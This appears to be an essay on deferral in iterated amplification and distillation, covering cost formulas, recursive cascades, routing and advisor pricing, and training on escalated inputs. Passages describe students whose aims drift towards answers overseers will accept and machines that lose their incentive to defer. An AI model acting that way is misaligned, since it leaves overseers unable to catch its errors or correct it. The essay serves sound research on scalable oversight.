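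A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), tested gates in 19 environments, including games, grid puzzles and simulated robot arms. Among gates trained on the test conditions, those that saw the raw input did better in 15 of the 19 than those that saw only the agent's internal information. Without such training, no method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was again hard to beat. The raw input contains the information a gate needs, but the gate still has to learn which differences matter.

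This is strong evidence about game-playing agents and weaker evidence about language models, which learn from far more varied data. Ahdritz and colleagues found information about what a larger model could resolve in the activations they probed. But a small student could still lose a distinction that rarely affected its teacher's answers in training.

### When the answer and the alarm fail together

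In CoinRun, the same gap made the agent miss the coin and kept it from asking about it. A distilled student can fail the same way, because it learns to judge its limits in the same training that teaches it to answer. If it never learned that warfarin matters, it will treat a warfarin patient's question about ibuprofen as routine and say that ibuprofen is fine.

If a student is wrong on 5% of inputs and its requests for help catch 90% of those errors, errors get through on 0.5% of inputs. Now suppose a fifth of the errors come from gaps that also prevent it from asking. If it still catches 90% of the others, errors get through on 1.4% of inputs, nearly three times as many. An average catch rate measured on familiar inputs would not reveal the difference.

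*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, makes asking central to IDA: each distilled agent learns to check with its overseer whenever it is uncertain what the overseer would approve of. The FAQ raises the objection that this caution could become distorted over many rounds. Christiano answers that the disposition has a simple core and reinforces itself, since a sufficiently cautious agent wants to discover more ways it could go wrong. He accepts that this may prove false, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about the whole approach. His answer addresses whether the student wants to ask, but a student willing to ask about warfarin still won't do so if it notices nothing unusual.

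A student may also fail to ask for help because its aims have drifted. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that an agent is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power, and each round of IDA extends both its tasks and its power. For example, if overseers stop at the first answer they like, repeated distillation favours students that quickly produce answers overseers accept, whether or not those answers are good. Such a student can be confident about which answer its overseer will accept, so it has no uncertainty to report.

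*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* discusses a related weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine defers to a person because the person knows more about what they want. If the machine's model of those wants is wrong, it can compute the wrong probabilities and lose its incentive to defer. A gate that checks the raw input, or a fixed rule, doesn't rely on the student to ask for help. But repeatedly selecting students that pass a check can also favour those that pass without being sound.

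The best argument for letting the student decide is that recognising a hard input may be much easier than solving it. For example, a student can identify a long sum by counting its digits. Taylor (2016) proposes training systems to notify people when the training data leave an answer badly under-determined, and cites KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning as a precedent for such guarantees. A KWIK learner must either predict accurately or admit that it does not know.

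Experiments suggest that some of this skill is general. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a model trained on database tasks to judge when to ask a human also got better at judging this on software engineering tasks, and vice versa. If the skill is general, a student might keep it on subjects where its answers are poor. But both kinds of task involve programming, and in experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Damani and colleagues, confidence training carried over only partly between more distant subjects.

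A better test would be to distil a student over several rounds with a known gap in its knowledge, for instance by removing every mention of one drug interaction from its training data. Researchers could then compare the student's own requests to hand over, a gate that reads its activations, a gate that reads only the input, and random handovers, all at the same deferral rate. If the student's requests catch errors from the gap about as often as other errors, it can still recognise difficulty where it lacks the knowledge to answer. If they catch errors from the gap no more often than random handovers do, it has lost that ability along with the knowledge. Researchers could test the effect of drift in the same way by training another student towards a slightly wrong aim. None of the experiments above used repeated rounds of distillation, so they don't show whether a student's ability to recognise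 difficulty would survive IDA. In deployment, developers could check a random sample of answered inputs to estimate how many errors the student fails to report, although finding rare gaps would take many checks.

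## How often a student can defer before it stops being cheap

A system with deferral pays for the student on every input and for the amplified system on the inputs that the student hands over. If C_S is the cost of a student call, C_A the cost of one run of the amplified system and d the deferral rate, then

average cost = C_S + d × C_A

If the student costs 1 per input and the amplified system costs 100, deferring 5% of inputs gives an average cost of 6, and deferring 20% gives 21. Even at 5%, the amplified system accounts for five sixths of the total, so halving the student's cost would save 8%, while halving the deferral rate would save 42%.

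The formula also limits how weak the student can be, because a low deferral rate can correct most of a student's errors only if it makes few of them. If the average cost can be at most 3, the student can defer 2% of inputs. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, deferral catches only a fifth of its errors, even with a perfect signal. If half of the handovers are false alarms, deferral catches a tenth.

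### Competing with less careful systems

Christiano wants a safe system to do a task about as well and as efficiently as any unsafe system that someone could build with similar techniques. If the safe system costs much more, competitive pressure gives developers a reason to build and use the unsafe one. At a deferral rate of 20%, the system costs only about a fifth as much as running the amplified system on everything, but for Christiano's purposes its cost should be compared with that of the unsafe system.

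Distillation makes IDA competitive, and every deferral gives back some of the saving. Suppose a call to the student costs 1 and a call to the stronger system costs 100. If a rival company trains a model of the same size with less care and answers everything in one call, IDA costs six times as much at a deferral rate of 5%. The gap disappears if the rival also spends 100 on the hardest 5% of inputs, as it might do for accuracy alone. Deferral hurts competitiveness only where it goes beyond what a less careful developer would pay for, most likely when the student hands over high-stakes inputs on which it is confident. A detector that flags 1% of messages for their stakes adds 1 to the average cost, as much as the student itself.

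Christiano accepts that a safe system could fall short of this standard and still help people in important ways. A hospital might pay six times as much for better answers about drug doses, though a company that offers a free chatbot probably would not.

### When deferrals cause further deferrals

In IDA, the amplified system consists largely of calls to the student. If the student can also defer during those calls, one deferral can set off others, and C_A is no longer fixed. The cascade papers discussed so far do not cover this case, so the calculation below is rough and unpublished.

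Suppose the student defers each question with probability d, each deferral leads to b new student calls, and those calls defer at the same rate. Let C be the expected cost of a question, including everything it sets off. The student's own attempt costs C_S. With probability d, the question then produces b further questions, each with an expected cost of C. Therefore

C = C_S + d × b × C

and solving for C gives

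C = C_S / (1 − d × b)

This ignores the overhead of splitting questions and combining answers. Each deferral causes d × b further deferrals on average. If this number is below 1, the deferrals eventually stop; otherwise, the expected cost is infinite. The results below assume that a student call costs 1 and a deferral leads to 20 more calls.

| Deferral rate | Further deferrals per deferral | Expected cost |
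|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4.5% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 1 | no finite value |

Close to the limit, a small mistake about the deferral rate is expensive, since going from 4% to 4.5% doubles the cost. Individual questions also vary widely around the average cost. At 4%, 96 questions in 100 cost 1 each, and the other four cost an average of 101 each.

The calculation is too pessimistic if subquestions are easier than the questions they come from, as they are supposed to be. Suppose the student defers 10% of users' questions and the rate halves at each level of subquestions. The expected compute is then about 6.3, whereas at a constant 10% it is infinite. In the scheme Evans and colleagues describe, each split produces tasks from an easier class, so the splitting has to end.

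A designer can also cap the depth of deferral. At a constant 10% deferral rate, each level has twice as many expected calls as the one above it, so with five levels of deferral the expected calls add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. The cap makes the student answer everything at the bottom level, including about three subquestions per user question that it would otherwise have handed over. Evans and colleagues' limit of n calls for the slow process has the same drawback.

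The calculation may be too optimistic in another respect, because the student may defer subquestions more often than users' questions. Subquestions arise only from questions the student found hard, and those written by a model may be unlike anything in its training data. If the student defers 1% of users' questions but 6% of subquestions, each deferred subquestion leads to 1.2 more deferrals on average. Without a cap, the expected number of deferrals is then infinite, even though the 1% rate looks harmless. A designer therefore has to measure the rate on subquestions separately. Training the next student on escalated inputs may lower both rates over time.

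### Adding a system in between

A designer might put a middle system, such as a single round of splitting, between the student and the full amplified system. Suppose the student uses 1 unit of compute per input and defers 10% of inputs, and the amplified system uses 100 units per input. The average is 11 units. If a middle system uses 10 units per input and settles half of what it receives, the average falls to 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. The middle system lowers the average as long as it settles more than a tenth of its inputs, which looks easy to do.

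In practice, extra stages have added little. Bouchard compared cascades of different lengths, using eight language models, five benchmarks and nine ways of scoring confidence. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard searched for the models and thresholds that did best on half of the questions, then measured their accuracy on the other half, repeating this with 50 random splits. The table gives the range across the nine scores, in percentage points and averaged over budgets.

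| Benchmark | Gain from allowing two models instead of one | Further gain from allowing three |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.3 to 3.9 | −0.95 to +0.27 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.3 to 7.2 | −0.50 to +0.43 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2.1 to 3.5 | −1.52 to −0.07 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 6.2 to 8.2 | −2.24 to −0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 4.7 to 7.3 | −0.21 to −0.01 |

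The gains from a second model are substantial because they are measured against the best single model that the same budget allows. Allowing three, four or five models instead of two brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

Overfitting explains part of this. The search often chose longer cascades because they did better on the questions used for choosing, but that advantage did not carry over to new questions. Even when Bouchard chose and tested on the same questions, so that overfitting could not reduce the gain, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget. The gain also depends on the confidence scores. With the simulated scores described earlier, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the benchmarks when the scores depended only on each model's own correctness. The gain vanished when the scores mostly reflected shared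 difficulty, as the AUROC identity would suggest.

Bouchard also works out how to set several thresholds under one budget. At the best setting, escalating the inputs at the margin of each threshold yields the same expected gain in accuracy per unit of expected cost. If one threshold yielded more, the designer could gain accuracy at the same expected cost by escalating more inputs there and fewer elsewhere.

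The study tested one pool of models on questions with a single right answer, so it doesn't rule out a useful middle stage in IDA, where the price gap may be much wider. It does suggest starting with one handoff and asking for evidence before adding another.

Spending more on deferral can lower accuracy. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested cascades of cheap models that judge whether a text contains a particular kind of false or unsupported statement. These models choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each. Unusually, the most accurate model went first and passed the items it was least sure of to weaker models.

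For factual contradictions, fabricated facts and claims that conflict with a source text, the cascade was most accurate when the first model passed on 20 to 30% of items. Its accuracy was then 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than the best single model's, counting errors on true and false texts equally. Passing on more items eventually lowered accuracy. For logical contradictions, passing on any items made the cascade less accurate.

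An amplified system should be stronger than its student, so IDA would normally escalate in the opposite direction. The result still applies when splitting a question does harm, for example by separating facts that belong together. In those cases t(x) is below s(x), and each extra deferral uses 100 units to get a worse answer.

### What an advisor costs

Anthropic's own results for its advisor tool, which lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one partway through a task, include some real prices and cover three pairs of models. Anthropic's model classes, in rising order of capability, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable.

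| Pair | Benchmark | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 advised by Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual (programming) | 2.7 points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% below Sonnet alone |
| Haiku 4.5 advised by Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp (web research) | 41.2%, compared with 19.7% for Haiku alone | Above Haiku alone, 85% below Sonnet alone |
| Sonnet 5 advised by Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro (programming) | About 92% of Fable's | 63% of Fable's |

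The first two rows come from Anthropic's announcement of the tool in April 2026. In the first, Sonnet ran with thinking mode on when alone and off when it had an advisor, so the saving may not come entirely from the advice. The Haiku pair doubled Haiku's score but was still 29% below Sonnet's. For the third pair, Anthropic's *Claude models explained* gives the cost and says the score was within 10% of Fable's. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* adds the 92% figure and reports that Sonnet consulted Fable about once per task.

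According to Anthropic, the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. The gains of 21.5 points for Haiku and 2.7 for Sonnet fit this, although they come from different benchmarks. It also follows from the deferral rule, because as s(x) approaches t(x), fewer calls improve the answer enough to justify making them. In IDA, the value of deferring in later rounds will depend on how much each new amplified system outperforms its student.

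A consultation can use more tokens than the short advice suggests, because the advisor also generates reasoning before it writes. The reasoning and advice typically total 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, but on one set of hard reasoning problems they totaled between 4,200 and 5,900. Capping the advisor's output at 2,048 tokens cut that output about sevenfold with no detectable loss of quality, though Anthropic tried only 40 problems per setting.

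The advisor also has to read the whole record of the task. At Opus 5's August 2026 price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a call that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,600 costs about 29 cents, including 25 cents for reading. A provider can store the text a model has processed and charge much less when the same model reads it again. But Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, points out that other models can't use that stored text. The advisor therefore has to process the executor's record from scratch, which costs the most late in a long task, when the record is longest.

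*Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) describes a test in which an advisor was not worth its cost. An agent had to approve each of ten invented car insurance claims, deny it, or pass it to a supervisor or a fraud unit. Each arrangement ran twice.

| Arrangement | Claims right, out of 10 | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, low effort | 10 and 10 | $0.121 |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 10 and 10 | $0.050 |
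| Sonnet 5, low effort | 9 and 8 | $0.050 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 as advisor | 8 and 8 | $0.063 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 and 4 | $0.019 |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 as advisor | 9 and 7 | $0.111 |
| Five Haiku 4.5 helpers, Sonnet 5 decides | 9 and 9 | $0.019 |

Haiku with an advisor cost more than twice as much as Sonnet at medium effort and got fewer claims right. Lehrburger reports that the claims on which the models consulted Opus were correct, and that the errors were borderline cases the cheaper model decided without consulting Opus. He recommends tying consultation to a simple signal, such as the size of the payout or a fraud score, because recognising the hard cases takes judgement that the cheaper model lacks. Ten claims are too few to distinguish arrangements that differ by one or two, but the pattern matches the confident errors described in earlier sections.

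The last row resembles a small amplified system. Haiku helpers each gather one kind of fact, and Sonnet decides from their findings and a condensed list of rules. This was much more accurate than Haiku alone and just as cheap. Splitting up the task saved money by reducing the text in each call, but the condensed rules left out an exception in the full manual, so the system wrongly denied the same claim both times.

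These results also suggest that a designer should compare the student with a stronger model run at low effort before building a deferral rule. Anthropic advises customers to start with its most capable generally available model and reduce its effort, because it often needs fewer steps and can cost less per task. Martin similarly notes that a stronger model at low effort can be cheaper than a weaker one at high effort. A cheap student loses its advantage if it takes many more steps to reach the same answer.

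### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's general router, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, applied the same trade-off to hundreds of millions of people. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model before either had answered, so it avoided the cost of a fast answer on hard questions. Such a router costs (1 − d) × C_S + d × C_A on average, only slightly less than trying the fast model first.

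*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that free users' use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% in four months. If these figures are shares of messages, and a reasoning answer costs 20 times as much as a fast one, the router roughly doubled the average cost per message, from at most 1.2 times the cost of a fast answer to 2.3 times. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, but it shows how even a 7% deferral rate can account for most of the cost of a free service.

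Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* dates the rollback described earlier to December 11, 2025. After that, free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest plan, had to select reasoning themselves if they wanted it, while the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* still described the router as choosing the Instant model when a question did not seem to need reasoning.

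The default for Free and Go users has since changed to GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's help pages list the same model behind the "Think" option, so Free users who select it get more computation from the same model rather than a larger model. This is closer to the amplified system in IDA than the original router was, except that the user decides when to escalate.

The episode is a small example of the pressure that worries Christiano. The slow answers and high costs behind the rollback were good commercial reasons to defer less, but they were unrelated to how often the fast model was wrong. A developer of a distilled student would face the same incentives and could lower the deferral rate just by changing a threshold.

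### The wait for a deferred answer

Average waiting time follows the same formula as average cost, but it is a poor guide to what users experience. If the student takes half a second, the amplified system takes a minute and the student defers 5% of questions, the average wait is 3.5 seconds. But 95% of questions are answered in half a second, and the other 5% take more than a minute.

When a cascade uses cheap models, response times can be short across the whole distribution. On factual contradictions, Liu and colleagues' best cascade took 0.36 seconds on average, compared with 0.28 seconds for its first model alone and 1.83 seconds for GPT-6 Sol, their general-purpose baseline. The cascade also matched GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at about 1% of the cost.

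Mid-task consultations cause pauses instead of one long wait. When the executor model calls Anthropic's advisor, its output stops until the complete advice arrives. For coding, Anthropic suggests instructing the executor to save its work before the final consultation, because the session might end during the call.

An amplified system can shorten the wait by answering subquestions at the same time. Suppose every call takes one second, and each deferral needs one call to split the question and one to combine the answers. A single level of deferral then takes four seconds, one each for the student's attempt, the split, the subanswers and the combination, whether there are two subquestions or 200. Each further level adds three seconds, so five nested levels take at most 16 seconds, even though the earlier example required an expected 63 student calls before overhead. This works only if no subquestion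 depends on another's answer and enough hardware is free to answer them all at once.

When the stronger system is a single larger language model, speculative decoding can also save time. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than producing one token. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check, replaces that token and continues. If the small model takes 10 milliseconds per token and the large one takes 50 per pass, four accepted tokens take 90 milliseconds instead of the 200 the large model would need alone. In the standard method, the check ensures that the output follows the large model's probabilities. A speculative cascade replaces this check with a deferral rule. Where the rule favours the small model, the system can keep a token that the large model would have been less likely to choose.

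This saves time more than computation, because the large model still processes every drafted token. It has no direct equivalent for an amplified system, which can't check a draft in one pass. A designer could instead start the amplified system alongside the student and cancel it if the student is confident. In the example above, that would cut the longest wait from 60.5 seconds to 60, but the amplified system would run for at least half a second on every question.

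## Escalated inputs as training data for the next student

When a student hands over an input, the amplified system's answer can also serve as a training example, so that the next student can handle similar inputs itself. The loop has five steps:

1. The student answers the inputs it is confident about and hands over the rest.
2. The amplified system answers the escalated inputs.
3. The system stores each escalated input with its answer.
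4. The next student trains on the stored pairs, usually together with earlier training data.
5. The designer sets the deferral threshold again for the new student.

Evans and colleagues suggested saving the slow process for training problems that the student has not mastered. If the student hands over 10% of the training questions, the loop needs a tenth as many slow runs as it would to answer them all. They also mention active learning, in which the training procedure picks the problems the student can learn most from. These are not always the ones the student is least sure of. For example, a student is unsure how a fair coin will land, but it learns nothing from a stored answer of "heads".

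The saving depends on knowing what the student has mastered. If the student gets an input wrong with high confidence, the amplified system never sees that input, so the stored pairs contain no correction for it.

### Learning from an expert's corrections

This loop comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest method records the expert at work and trains on the recording. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this can fail. A program that errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead to situations the expert never met. At an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

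Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The program acts, the expert labels each situation the program reached with the action it would have taken, and the next version trains on all the data so far. In a kart-racing game, a program trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program trained only on the expert's play had no examples of what to do when it was right up against one. With DAgger, the program got stuck at obstacles during training, and the expert's labels for those situations taught it how to get free.

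In IDA, the model learns to split questions as well as answer them, so a bad split can produce subquestions that a good split never would. The training data has to include those subquestions for the next student to handle them. A student that answers unrelated questions doesn't have this problem, because its answers don't affect which question comes next.

DAgger needs the expert's answer in every situation. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2017) introduced SafeDAgger, which needs fewer of these answers. They trained a classifier to predict whether a simulated car's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When it predicted a large difference, the expert took over, and only those moments went into the new training data. They then retrained both the driving model and the classifier.

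SafeDAgger used 70,000 expert labels over three rounds. DAgger queried the expert on up to 390,000 camera images in each round, which is up to 39 times as many queries as SafeDAgger made in the last round and about 17 times as many overall. Zhang and Cho kept only as many of these images as SafeDAgger had used. Before the first round, the SafeDAgger car needed the expert 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. This share fell as training went on, and after three rounds the car completed its test laps without help.

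The expert in these experiments was a program, but a human expert has limited time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set a budget, such as requests for help in 1% of time steps. The robot asks for help when its situation is too novel, measured by disagreement among several trained copies of its model, or too risky, measured by a learned estimate of its chance of finishing the task. Each threshold is the value that only 1% of past situations exceeded. Because each threshold gets the whole budget, the robot asked for help in nearly 2% of steps in one experiment.

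In that experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg.

| Method | Human actions per successful training episode | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| A person decides when to step in | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
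| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger also received the most human actions, which may explain part of its lead but probably not all of it, since the version that used only the risk measure received nearly as many and did much worse. Hoque and colleagues argue that predicted disagreement, SafeDAgger's signal, is a poor measure of risk, because a large difference from the expert is harmless while the arm moves through empty space and a small one can ruin a grasp. Deferring when the model's confidence is low has the same weakness if some errors do more harm than others.

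This kind of budget also keeps the deferral rate roughly constant. The robot hands over its worst 1% of situations whether it is early in training or nearly perfect, so as it improves, it makes fewer errors but hands over about as often.

### Language models that learn from their escalations

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, applied the DAgger idea to a cascade that classifies a stream of texts. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are logistic regression, a small language model (BERT-base, with 110 million parameters) and GPT-3.5 Turbo. At first, every text goes to GPT-3.5, and its answers train the two smaller models without any human labels. The answers also train a small network for each model that predicts the probability that the model's answer differs from GPT-3.5's. A text moves up a level when that probability is above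 one half.

On film reviews, GPT-3.5 handled all of the first 160 inputs, but only about 30% by the time nearly 4,000 had arrived. The table compares results for one cap on calls per task with those of a BERT-base model that learned from the same number of GPT-3.5 labels and answered every input itself.

| Task | Most GPT-3.5 calls allowed, as a share of inputs | Cascade | GPT-3.5 alone | Distilled BERT-base alone |
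|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 30% | 92.5% | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Hate speech, share found | 11% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 64.4% |
| Emotions, accuracy | 70% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 63.4% |
| Fact-checking, accuracy | 86% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

The share of hate speech found is more informative than accuracy, because a model that never flagged any would be right 89% of the time. The cascade came close to GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but on fact-checking, GPT-3.5 itself could still supply most of the answers.

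Ramírez, Lindemann and colleagues (2023), in *Cache & Distil*, asked which inputs to escalate when the number of calls to the large model is fixed. They call the loop neural caching because the student acts like a memory of the large model's past answers. After every 1,000 inputs, they retrained their student, a small T5 model, from scratch on all the answers collected so far. The table gives averages over four classification tasks and a range of budgets.

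| Inputs sent to the large model | Accuracy of the whole system | Accuracy of the last student alone |
|---|---|---|
| The first ones to arrive, until the budget runs out | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Those least like earlier escalated inputs | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Those with the highest entropy | 74.1% | 70.5% |
| Those where the student's top two answers are closest | 75.7% | 70.1% |
| Those on which recent students disagree | 75.5% | 70.6% |

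Escalating hard inputs, rather than the first ones to arrive, raised the whole system's accuracy by about a point but made almost no difference to the student. This suggests that a good deferral rule helps mainly by improving the immediate answers, and that an escalated input is about as useful for training as any other.

The disagreement rule compares the current student with its four predecessors. It suits IDA, which already produces a series of students, but it requires five model calls per input.

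Inter-Cascade, a system by Wu and colleagues, stores escalated answers without retraining any model. The strong model writes a general strategy for solving similar problems along with its answer. For each new question, the system finds the two most similar stored questions and adds their strategies to the weak model's prompt. *IC-Cache* (2025) similarly reuses past requests as examples in the prompt, with a router that adapts over time.

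The weak model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the strong one Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each cell below compares an ordinary cascade with Inter-Cascade. The last column, calculated from Wu and colleagues' figures, is the share of all questions that the weak model kept but did not answer correctly.

| Benchmark | Questions sent to the strong model | Accuracy on answered questions | Change in cost | Wrong answers kept by the weak model |
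|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic (mathematics) | 59% → 31% | 66.0% → 70.4% | −50% | 30% → 28% |
| GSM-Plus (mathematics) | 46% → 32% | 52.8% → 58.3% | −30% | 36% → 34% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 49% → 24% | 65.2% → 71.6% | −52% | 22% → 22% |
| NASA-History (facts) | 27% → 23% | 71.9% → 72.6% | −16% | 18% → 19% |

The mathematics sets contain many variants of the same problems, so a stored strategy should help most there. The saving was much smaller on the NASA questions, which have no such variants. The strategy itself was essential, since the weak model sent 65% of the NASA questions to the strong one when the prompt contained only the similar questions and their answers. In IDA, the stored strategy could be the way the amplified system split a question.

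Inter-Cascade halved the calls to the strong model on two benchmarks, as the weak model learned to answer many questions it used to hand over. But the number of confident wrong answers that the weak model kept instead of deferring barely changed on any benchmark. The thresholds were lenient, tolerating errors in 20 to 60% of the weak model's answers, so a stricter system would let fewer errors through.

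### Errors that never reach the amplified system

Using escalated inputs to train the next student introduces selection bias, because the current student's confidence determines which of its answers are corrected. Suppose a student receives 10,000 inputs, escalates 10% and gets 1% of the rest wrong. The amplified system answers the 1,000 escalated inputs, and the next student learns from those answers. The current student's answers to the other 9,000 include 90 errors that nobody has seen. Training on other examples may happen to correct some of these errors, but they aren't marked as wrong in the stored data.

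The bias also affects the deferral rule. Nie and colleagues can train theirs only on inputs that reached GPT-3.5, since only those have a label. SafeDAgger's classifier learns from the expert's own driving and from moments it has already flagged. If it wrongly classifies a new situation as safe, the situation gets no label that could correct the mistake. Ordinary DAgger avoids this by having the expert label every situation.

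Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to send a random sample of answered inputs to the amplified system regardless of the student's confidence. Checking 2% of the 9,000 takes 180 runs, 18% more than the escalations alone, and finds about two of the 90 errors, with a 16% chance of finding none. Nie and colleagues also send some inputs straight to GPT-3.5 at random, but they reduce the probability over time, so this protection fades as the small models answer more of the inputs. The random questions in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also become rarer. In IDA, the checks should continue in every round because the teacher keeps changing.

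Correcting two errors out of 90 does little by itself. The checks are mainly useful for estimating how many errors are hidden, and even that estimate is rough. Under the bound used in selective prediction, two errors in 180 answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.5%, or 310 hidden errors instead of 90.

Two examples can still help a lot if they expose a common cause. If many of the 90 errors come from ignoring warfarin, a designer may need to see only one to notice the problem and write more training questions about it. Rare gaps are harder to find. If a gap causes only five errors per round, checking 2% of questions has a 10% chance of catching at least one in that round and a 64% chance over ten rounds. A designer can check more often where the stakes are high, such as 20% of questions about drug doses.

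Since the amplified system is the judge, the checks still miss any errors that it shares with the student.

### Restoring the balance of the data

The 1,000 escalated inputs and 180 random checks are a distorted sample of what the student sees, because escalated inputs make up 85% of the stored pairs but only 10% of all inputs. Suppose the answer is "dangerous" for 10% of all questions about combining two drugs, but for half of the escalated ones. A student trained only on the escalated questions may learn to warn people far too often.

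Reweighting corrects this by weighting each example by the inverse of its chance of being selected. An escalated input has a weight of 1, and a randomly checked one has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, because it stands for 50 answered inputs. The 180 checks then count as 9,000, and the weighted data have the same mix as the original 10,000. This only works if every answered input had some chance of being checked, because weighting can't replace kinds of input that are missing from the data.

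The price is a noisier result. A common measure of how much a weighted sample is worth is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / (1,000 + 180 × 2,500) ≈ 222

The 1,180 stored pairs therefore estimate an average over all inputs about as precisely as 222 pairs drawn at random. If the amplified system gets one of the checked inputs wrong, that mistake also counts 50 times in training. A designer needs the full weights to estimate the student's overall error rate, but could limit them to, say, 10 when training the next student, which would reduce noise but introduce some distortion.

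It is unclear whether the next student needs to be trained on escalated inputs. In Ramírez and colleagues' experiments, choosing the inputs on which the student's top two answers were closest, rather than the first to arrive, lowered the final student's accuracy by about one point on fact-checking and on science questions. It raised accuracy by about one point on emotions and half a point on film reviews. The training data also included 100 or 1,000 examples not selected for difficulty, which may have limited any skew toward hard inputs. Keeping the data from earlier rounds, as DAgger does, should have a similar effect.

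Filling the gap with the student's own confident answers would take less work than random checks, but it would add the 90 hidden errors to the training data as if they were correct.

### What happens over several rounds

The deferral rate should fall as each student learns to handle the inputs the previous one deferred. Zhang and Cho measured such a fall, as did Nie and colleagues. A lower rate alone is weak evidence of progress, because the rate also falls when a student only becomes more confident. If it drops from 10% to 5% and random checks find no more errors than before, the student has probably improved. In IDA, the rate may also rise again at the start of a round, since each round moves on to harder tasks. The input streams in these experiments changed little. Ramírez and colleagues kept theirs the same throughout. Nie and colleagues' largest change of subject was to hold back all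 reviews of comedies until the last third of the stream, which did not lower accuracy.

A student of fixed size eventually stops improving. When Nie and colleagues distilled GPT-3.5 into logistic regression for fact-checking, accuracy was 56.5% with 700 labels, 57.8% with 2,000 and 57.1% with 2,800, compared with about 50% for guessing. BERT-base was still improving, from 61.7% to 70.8%. DAgger is likewise guaranteed only to produce a program about as good as the best one that the chosen type of model can represent. If a student cannot learn to multiply in one call, escalating more multiplication questions will not help. Its deferral rate then stops falling, and if that rate is still too high for subquestions, the recursive computation described earlier can grow without limit. The designer would need a larger student, or a rule that sends such questions to the amplified system without trying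 to distil them.

More frequent retraining seems to add little. When Ramírez and colleagues retrained every 100 inputs instead of every 1,000, the whole system's accuracy rose by at most half a point under the two best rules.

The designer cannot set each new student's threshold from escalated inputs alone, because the old student was unsure about all of them and the threshold has to work on inputs that a student is sure about. The random checks can be used for this if the designer keeps them out of training, but 180 are too few for a strict target. Even if all 180 answers were right, they would only be enough to certify an error rate of at most 1.7%. The escalated pairs can still supply reference answers for a method such as CaOPD.

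Nie and colleagues update their deferral rule continuously, while Wu and colleagues keep a fixed threshold. The main results in all these studies are success rates, accuracy and numbers of calls. These don't show whether a student's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones over repeated rounds of training.

The teacher was also fixed in all of these experiments, whether it was a person, a driving program or a large language model. In IDA, however, each student's hidden errors can spread to the next through the teacher's answers. Students may tolerate some of this noise. Ramírez and colleagues' large model was wrong on 9% to 32% of inputs, depending on the task, and discarding its wrong answers raised the last student's accuracy by only about two points. But in IDA, unlike in that experiment, such errors would feed into the next teacher. Nobody has yet measured whether they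 would build up faster than escalation removes them.
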